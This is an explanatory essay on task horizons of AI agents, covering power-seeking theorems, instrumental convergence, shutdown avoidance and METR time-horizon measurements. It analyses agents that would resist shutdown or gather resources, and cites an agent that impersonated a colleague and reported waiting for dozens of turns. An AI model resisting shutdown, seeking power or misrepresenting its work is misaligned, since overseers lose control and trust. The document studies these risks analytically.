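# Whether the tasks people give AI agents are becoming open-ended and long-horizon

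## What makes an assigned task long-horizon or open-ended

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. Most current agents are built on a large language model and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People use them to write software, do research and handle office work.

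Several AI safety researchers have argued, partly through mathematical theorems, that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to gain or keep power if they pursue those goals over a long enough future. Much ordinary work ends sooner, as when a plumber fixes a tap and leaves. Whether the argument applies to real agents therefore depends partly on what people ask them to do, and on whether those tasks are becoming longer or more open-ended.

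### Agents and delegation

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, lists four properties of such systems instead of defining "agent" strictly, because no strict definition is widely accepted. The properties come from Alan Chan and colleagues' *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). An agentic system can reach a goal without being told exactly how, affects the world with little human mediation, behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective, and plans. A system can have each property to a greater or lesser degree.

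Definitions of an AI agent differ on how far ahead the system must plan. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that some definitions stress planning over a long time horizon, while others require only that the system meet an objective its designer set, however long that takes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith does not require the planning to be ongoing or open-ended, so a system can qualify if it plans skilfully once it has a task but has no objective between tasks. Since calling a system an agent does not establish how long its horizon is, the next thing to examine is the task it is assigned.

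Delegating a task to an agent gives it the authority to carry the task out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that delegation also unavoidably gives the agent a good deal of discretion, because instructions are short. Someone who types "fix a piece of code" has not said which files the agent may change, what it should report afterwards, or which tools, accounts or computing power it may acquire along the way.

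*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics on which delegated tasks differ. It lists difficulty separately from duration, and the effort needed to check the result separately from how much success is a matter of taste. It omits how far into the future the results still count, which is the characteristic that matters most for the argument about power.

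### Why resources help with so many goals

Stephen Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The goal doesn't mention computing power or money, but acquiring both becomes a subgoal because the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Carlsmith suggests putting the point in terms of options. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to an outcome that ranks high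 on its objective. *Power* here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's present position.

Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", since an agent that still exists later can still act to promote the goal. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, instead considers an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own cognition would only delay the delivery. Gallow also objects to Bostrom's reasoning on the grounds that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many ends, but the time needed to earn it is worth more to Gallow than the money.

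On this view, gaining power takes effort now and helps only later, so a task that ends soon leaves little time to benefit from it. Agents can still learn to seek control in short tasks. OpenAI trained two teams of software agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena, and both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. They were rewarded only for hiding or finding, but the blocks were useful within the game. With more time, an agent can put more effort into gaining control and wait longer for the benefit.

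### Task length, running time and objective horizon

People use "long-horizon" for three quantities that need separate names.

*Task length* is how long a skilled human would need to do the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measure on it. The *METR time horizon* is the task length at which a curve fitted to an agent's results predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The horizon measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. The paper adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

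The parts of a long task in this sense must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a task lasting many hours is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried.

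*Running time* is the clock time an agent spends working on an assignment. It can be a poor guide to difficulty, because a long run may be a sign that something has gone wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The paper distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty.

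*Objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes still count toward the objective the agent is given. The theorems about power concern this quantity. Carlsmith makes a related distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where an episode is, roughly, the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. A model with a "within-episode goal" gives no weight to what happens after the episode, while a model with a "beyond-episode goal" does. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann describe "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales or unfamiliar situations. They note that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than the same goal with a cut-off date. Both works are about goals that a system acquires through training, and the horizon of those goals need not match the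 horizon of the objective it is assigned.

Human involvement complicates all three quantities. An *intervention* is a human correction or new instruction while an agent is working on an assignment. METR (2026) asks whether an agent with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. It answers that there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human. The difference also matters for the objective, since an agent that works for a month and gets new instructions every morning may in effect have had thirty short assignments.

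### Where a task ends

A *bounded task* has a recognisable end, after which further work gains nothing. An *open-ended task* has no end point or measure of success fixed in advance, so the agent can always do more or do better. Open-ended tasks can still have deadlines. A firm that wants the best market report an agent can write by Friday has set an open-ended task, but the objective horizon is short if the firm doesn't care what happens after Friday. An open-ended task with no end date, such as keeping a business profitable, is a *standing objective*.

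Designers of software agents drew a similar distinction long before language models. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) contrasts achievement goals, which an agent usually drops on reaching them, with maintenance goals, which require it to keep some condition true indefinitely. Its example is a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more. The goal stays in force after the rover recharges. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses the distinction, with the term "transient goals" for those a self-driving car can set aside once it reaches the target. Maintenance goals can also have an end condition, which a standing objective lacks. The rover's battery goal, for example, lapses once the rover has explored a certain rock and a certain canyon.

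A task may remain open-ended even when the instruction specifies an end. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron. Suppose the deadline is 1 pm, and the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The goal then has a place, a time limit and a maximum score. But if the broomstick maximises expected utility, it maximises the probability that the cauldron is at least 90% full, and that probability never reaches exactly 1 because a camera or a memory chip might be faulty. If one more bucket raises it from 0.990 to 0.991, adding the bucket is the better plan, and the same is true of the next bucket, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

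Arbital's remedy is to change the decision rule so that any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable and the agent can stop once it has carried one out. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips keeps recounting them forever, provided it sacrifices nothing it values by doing so. These are thought experiments about ideal maximisers, and real agents may behave quite differently. They do show that whether a task is bounded depends partly on how the system decides it has done enough, so the wording of the assignment cannot settle the matter alone.

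### Four assignments compared

A mathematician might ask an agent to prove a conjecture that would take a specialist a month to prove but might take the agent a day. The task ends once there is a correct proof, and nothing that happens later makes the result better or worse.

A website owner asks an agent to check every minute for six weeks that the site is up, and to send a message if it is not. The agent runs for six weeks, but each check would take a person a few seconds, so by METR's rule about repeated problems this is a few-second task repeated about sixty thousand times.

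A task can take little time and still have a long-horizon objective. Suppose a town asks an agent which species of tree to plant along a road, and will judge the choice by how many trees are alive in ten years. A forester would need an hour to answer, and the agent needs minutes. If the agent does nothing after answering, the long horizon affects only what it recommends. If it can keep acting, the objective also gives it a reason to stay in operation and to influence who waters the trees.

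A shop owner might tell an agent to keep the shop profitable. Most of the decisions involved are small, such as reordering stock or changing a price, but the assignment as a whole has no task length because no human could finish it.

| Assignment | Task length | Running time | Objective horizon | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a conjecture | A month | Perhaps a day | Until the proof exists | A correct proof |
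| Watch a website | Seconds, many times over | Six weeks | Six weeks | A fixed date |
| Choose the trees | An hour | Minutes | Ten years | The answer ends the work, but results count for ten years |
| Keep a shop profitable | Minutes per decision, none for the whole | Indefinite | Indefinite | None |

The tasks involving the trees and the shop have the kind of long objectives that the theorems are about, though neither would rank as unusually long on a scale of task length. The proof would rank as the longest, but its objective is only to reach the answer.

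### The forecast as a chain

The forecast that agents will seek power because of the work people give them has five steps:

1. Agents become able to do tasks that would take a person weeks, months or years.
2. People assign such tasks to them.
3. The assignments lose their end points, so that outcomes far in the future count.
4. The system acts on the long objective it receives.
5. The system has the chance to gain power, and gaining it serves the objective.

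Each of the five steps needs its own evidence. Even if each step is likely to hold, all five together may not be. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

An agent that can do a task may still not be assigned it, because some work is worth automating only at very high reliability. METR puts the required reliability at 98% or more for certain tasks, far above the 50% in its headline measure. Long tasks are also not necessarily open-ended, as the month-long proof shows. Training comes between the third step and the fourth, and it may leave a system with a shorter or longer horizon than its instructions have.

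The last step depends on the system's situation and on what it can represent. An agent without money, permissions or access to other computers has few means of gaining power. It also needs what *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calls strategic awareness, a model of the world good enough to work out what would follow from having more computing power, or from people trying to switch it off. AlphaGo plans well but lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go. Gallow's objection applies even to an agent with both access and awareness, since power may not be worth what it takes to acquire.

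A system could also reach the fourth step without the third. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that training on long tasks, such as running a large organisation, might produce goals with a broad scope, and that such goals might also emerge when a system generalises beyond its training. An agent with such goals could pursue a long-term objective while doing a task with a clear end, so assigning only bounded tasks would offer less protection than it seems to.

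## How the time horizon enters the power-seeking theorems

An agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to seek power it could use only later. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into theorems about idealised agents. An earlier version was titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), where "farsighted" describes an agent that gives the distant future nearly full weight. Some results in the final version hold for any horizon, but others, which cover far more situations, require an infinite one.

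### States, rewards and the definition of power

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of *states* the world can be in and a finite set of *actions*. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives R(s) whenever it is in state s. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

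The *discount rate*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later, γ² if two steps later, and so on. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, weighted this way, and an *optimal policy* is one with the highest possible value.

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. This is about 10 when γ is 0.9 and about 1,000 when it is 0.999. The time this covers depends on the length of a step. If γ is 0.99 and a step lasts a minute, reward an hour away keeps about 55% of its value, and reward a day away keeps less than a millionth. If a step lasts a day, reward two months away keeps about 55%.

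The formal measure of power, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals, is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy starting there, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a sum over the whole future into a reward per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

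Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the agent must choose one of two final states and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers. With three final states, it is 3/4. The 2019 version compares the position with two final states to one with three, where the agent must first wait a step. The second position has a POWER of (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which exceeds 2/3 only if γ is above 2/3. A position with more options can therefore have less POWER for a short-sighted agent.

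The definition assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

### What holds at every discount rate

In a simple example, an agent can either enter state A and stay there permanently, or enter a corridor that leads to B or C, where it would also stay permanently. At γ = 0 the agent counts only the reward of the next state, so it compares A with the corridor and ignores B and C. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each choice is best for half of all reward functions.

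When γ is close to 1, nearly all the value comes from the state where the agent ends up. A, B and C are equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering the corridor is best for about two thirds of reward functions. The 2019 version proves more generally that, for independent rewards, no action is favoured across goals at γ = 0. It also proves that if every path ends in a state where the agent stays, then in the limit as γ approaches 1, the share of reward functions favouring a group of final states equals that group's share of all reachable final states.

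The final version no longer requires rewards to be independent. It takes any reward function and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if at least as many of these reassignments support it as oppose it.

Two of the results apply at every γ from 0 to 1. Under Proposition 6.6, if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. Proposition 6.9 extends this to actions. If one action opens up a copy of every option that another action opens up, and the agent cannot reach the same places another way, the action with more options tends to increase POWER and to be optimal.

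In one example, an agent chooses between a left-hand room and a right-hand room and cannot leave the one it enters. Each room has two spots, and the agent can move between them. It can stay at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room. The right-hand room therefore offers a copy of every option in the left-hand room, plus the option to stay at the second spot, so going right tends to be optimal whether the agent looks two steps ahead or two million.

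The copy has to match step for step, including how long each path takes. If the entrance to the right-hand room were longer, the match would fail, even though the room would still offer more once the agent was inside. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Most ways of gaining power in the real world involve this kind of delay, so the results that hold at every horizon don't cover those cases.

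### Average reward and the case of shutdown

At γ = 1 the sum of rewards may be infinite, so the theorems use *average reward*, the reward per step over an endless future. Rewards from any finite stretch of time don't affect this average, so it depends only on the pattern the agent settles into permanently, which might be staying in one state or cycling through several.

A state tends to have more POWER than another at γ = 1 if the patterns within its reach include a copy of those within the other's reach (Proposition 6.12). Policies with the highest average reward tend to end up in the larger of two such sets of patterns (Theorem 6.13). In particular, they tend not to end up in any given state where the agent could stay forever (Corollary 6.14). These results cover many more environments because the routes no longer have to match, only the places where they end.

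Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to shutdown, which they model as a state the agent can't leave. Shutdown is then only one of many outcomes the agent could settle into, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of patterns the agent could settle into. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

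The corollary is compatible with agents visiting states in which they could stop. A robot may idle in the middle of a room for a while, since it can leave again, but it tends not to stay there forever.

The 2019 version analyses a small grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. With independent rewards, 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding a state that represents shutdown. If the agent will end up in that state unless it intervenes, the same 10/11 favour preventive action, however complex. This conclusion depends entirely on the infinite horizon. Spending a thousand steps disabling an off switch doesn't lower the agent's average reward over an infinite future, but it would use up all of a thousand-step task.

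### How close to 1 is close enough

Nobody assigns an agent a task that runs forever and weights all future rewards equally. Turner and colleagues deal with this partly by proving that POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1.

The proof does not establish how close that is, and it concerns which actions increase POWER, not which are optimal. Turner and colleagues leave the matching result about optimal actions to future work, and they show that the action leading to more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, a move that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative, with a POWER of 2/3, is optimal for the other two thirds.

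A result from elsewhere in the theory of decision processes applies to a single, known reward function. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold below 1. If an agent's discount factor γ is above it, every policy that is optimal for discounted reward is also optimal for average reward. A sufficiently patient agent therefore behaves like one with an endless horizon, even though it still discounts future reward. The paper also derives an upper bound on the threshold.

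But the threshold varies with the goal. One example in the 2019 version amounts to a choice between a reward just below 1 and a reward of 1 that comes a step later. If the smaller reward is 0.99, the agent waits only when γ is above 0.99, and if it is 0.9999, γ must be above 0.9999. No single γ is high enough for every reward function, although the share for which it is too low shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

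These theorems are about keeping options open and staying in operation, and none of them shows that agents will accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

### When a detour for resources pays

A simple calculation, not taken from the theorems, illustrates how the horizon affects the case for gathering resources. Suppose an agent produces one unit of output per step, but can stop for k steps to acquire resources such as computing power and then produce m units per step.

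Suppose first that the assignment is to produce as much as possible forever, with discount rate γ. Without the detour, total discounted output is 1/(1 − γ). With it, output starts k steps later at m times the rate, so the total is mγᵏ/(1 − γ). The detour increases the total if mγᵏ > 1.

Now suppose the agent has a deadline of T steps and must produce as much output as possible by then, without discounting. It produces T units if it starts straight away and m(T − k) if it takes the detour, so the detour produces more if T > mk/(m − 1). The same threshold applies to the size of the job if the agent must produce a fixed amount as fast as possible. A job of N units takes N steps without the detour and k + N/m steps with it, so the detour is faster if N > mk/(m − 1).

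For a detour of 10 steps that doubles output, the thresholds are γ > 0.933 and a job of more than 20 steps. Other detours need much more patience:

| Output multiplied by | Length of detour | Endless output: pays if γ is above | Deadline or fixed amount: pays if the job is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 steps | 0.933 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 100 steps | 0.993 | 200 steps |
| 1.1 | 100 steps | 0.999 | 1,100 steps |
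| 10 | 100 steps | 0.977 | 111 steps |

As γ approaches 1, γᵏ also approaches 1 for any fixed k, so any detour that raises output at all is worth taking once γ is high enough. This limit matches the average-reward case, in which delay carries no penalty.

A long bounded task can therefore also reward gaining resources, but only while enough work remains. An agent with 100 units to produce saves 40 steps by taking the 10-step detour at the start. If only 15 units remain, the detour would delay the agent, and once the task is finished, more resources are of no use to it.

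The kind of limit matters more when the agent can repeat the detour, doubling its output each time. If the agent must produce 100 units as fast as possible, it should double three times and finish after 42.5 steps, because a fourth doubling would take longer than it saved. If the agent must produce as much as possible in 100 steps, it should use the first 80 for eight doublings and the last 20 for production. Both tasks end, but no amount of output is enough in the second, so the agent spends most of its time on growth. With no deadline and γ above 0.933, another doubling is always better than starting production, so the agent would put production off for as long as it could keep doubling.

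A series of short tasks can have the same effect as one long task if the agent's objective covers the whole series. The 2019 version describes an agent that periodically receives a task from a known range and has as much free time as it needs in between. To collect the most reward over time, it should spend that free time moving to the state with the most POWER, which is the state from which it could do best on average across those tasks. An agent that cares only about its current task has no reason to do this.

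The calculation leaves out the risk of failure. If the attempt to gain resources works with probability q and otherwise ruins the project, the condition for endless output becomes qmγᵏ > 1. Even a perfectly patient agent should refuse a gamble that doubles output if the chance of success is below a half. If success would multiply output by 100, the agent should accept any chance of success above 1 in 100. The amount of power available can therefore matter as much as the horizon.

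### When near-absolute power is within reach

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how the amount of power matters in a framework with no discount rate. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. It has more power at a given point if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Its utility function is chosen at random, without favouring any outcome in advance.

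If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. More money or computing power might extend the set this way, since it could raise the chance of success at almost anything.

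Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, which makes power hard to rank. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the other nine at 1 in 12 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome should choose the first branch, while an agent that only wants to bring about one particular outcome should choose the second, because 1 in 4 is better than 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

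This difficulty disappears when the power is absolute. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It includes every lottery that any other position offers, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better elsewhere. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only slightly when the available lotteries do. Tarsney concludes that the results predict much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks.

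*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) supports the same conclusion with a different argument. It extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures and shows that as the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of these procedures' possible settings lead to power-seeking.

The best reply is that even an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power may have little to gain from it. Tarsney allows for this by making an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, as they are in many bounded tasks. Suppose an agent is 99% likely to prove a theorem with the resources it has. A bid for control that would guarantee the proof if it succeeded, but has a 5% chance of getting the agent shut down first, would make the proof less likely. If the bid were almost free of risk, the remaining 1% could still be reason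 enough to try it, just as a small chance of failure is reason enough for the broomstick to keep adding water. An agent told to make as much profit as it can may have much more to gain from power, because its ordinary prospects may fall far short of the best possible outcome. Open-ended goals therefore strengthen the case for seeking power even in a framework without a discount rate.

### From seeking power to disempowering people

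A tendency to prefer power is not enough to show that AI poses a catastrophic risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues that the theorems do not establish it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

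One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems suggest an agent would resist shutdown, which matters if it is already trying to disempower people, but do not show that it would try. Having more POWER only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues themselves write that they do not yet formally understand when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

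Tarsney gives the best reply, which is that one agent can have power without taking it from another. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it, so gaining power means taking some from others. Tarsney leaves open how often this happens and how much power agents take from each other.

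Thorstad also questions whether counting options means much. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of whatever the alternatives offer, and by the same theorems most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy fix. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, in which case the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown too.

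A defender can answer by considering one particular goal instead of relying on the count. An agent told to maximise a shop's profits earns nothing by counting sheep, however many ways of counting them there are, and it also earns nothing after a shutdown, so Dreamland offers no protection against it. But an argument about one goal doesn't support any claim about what most goals would favour.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make robbery the better choice, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have had the swapped values. Likewise, if an AI system has learned reasonable values from reasonable training data, its harmlessness is not mere luck. Thorstad adds that current language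 models understand moral instructions well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right reasons.

Turner had already answered that an AI may know what people want and not do it, if its objective is something else. Turner and colleagues also accept that goals are not random, since designers try to specify good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

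The objection is weaker against a forecast based on the tasks people assign, because the assignment supplies the goal and nobody has to guess what a random goal would favour. A shop's profits depend on stock, money and staying in business, whatever most rearrangements of the goal would reward. But the theorems also give such a forecast less support, since they concern tendencies across many goals. For a particular assignment, whether seeking power is worthwhile depends, as in the detour example, on how much the extra resources would add, how long and how risky it would be to get them, and how much of the objective would still lie ahead.

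## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

The first step of the forecast is that agents become able to do tasks that would take a person weeks, months or years. Most of the evidence comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the METR time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster in recent years, and by November 2026 the leading agents could do software tasks that take a person about a working week.

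### Timing people

METR's original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster. A computer scores every result, so all the tasks are bounded and have a clear criterion of success.

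METR measured how long the tasks take by hiring professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents and worked as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which one slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no human times for 21 tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates.

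The contractors METR hires are new to the code they work on, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours.

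### Fitting the curve and reading it

METR next runs the agent on each task several times, eight in the original study and six now. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored with a number, the agent must match human performance to succeed. On the eight-hour machine learning research tasks, for example, it must match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also check whether the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

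METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The curve is equivalent to this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% METR time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and β that best fit the runs. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of β.

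Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a β of 1. An eight-hour task is four times as long as h, so the agent's chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as h, so the chance is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%. The agent therefore has a 50% METR time horizon of two hours and an 80% METR time horizon of 30 minutes. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon.

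The same curve gives a length of about two and a half minutes at 98% reliability, but there is little reason to trust the curve at that end. METR does not report a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

Even the 80% figure can mislead, because it can fall when an agent improves. METR points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. Suppose the agent in the example gets better at very long tasks and no worse at anything else. The new results might raise h from 120 to 130 minutes and flatten the curve, lowering β from 1 to 0.8. The agent's 80% METR time horizon would then drop from 30 minutes to 23.

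The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% METR time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has just failed a two-hour task, its chance of succeeding on a second try is therefore less than even.

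### Separable work and working alone

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. By the same rule, searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts is not one long task, because many readers could divide the text among themselves. The agent in the example, with its two-hour METR time horizon, would solve about 667 of a thousand separate one-hour problems. The same curve gives it a 0.2% chance of completing one connected thousand-hour task, but that estimate extends the curve far past any task METR has used.

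The calculation leaves out the agent's running time, so the figure also does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents often finish sooner than people because they need fewer steps. They can write in one attempt a program that a person would revise several times, and they have less to look up.

### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% METR time horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which gave a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days. The researchers trusted the growth rate more than any single model's time horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the time horizons together.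 The o3 result was above the line, which could mean that growth had sped up.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 on the old one. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days.

Much of this change came from the choice of tasks. The figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a small effect.

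With a doubling time of 207 days, the METR time horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year. With a doubling time of 131 days it grows about 7-fold, and with 89 days it grows about 17-fold.

| Model | Release date | 50% METR time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
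| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR in January 2026. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% figures more for recent models than for older ones. The correction lowered some recent models' figures by up to 20%. METR noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as agents neared the top of the task suite.

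The intervals in the table widen for the same reason. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the highest estimate at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had made that forecast look much too conservative, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), though Cotra did not take the exact number literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

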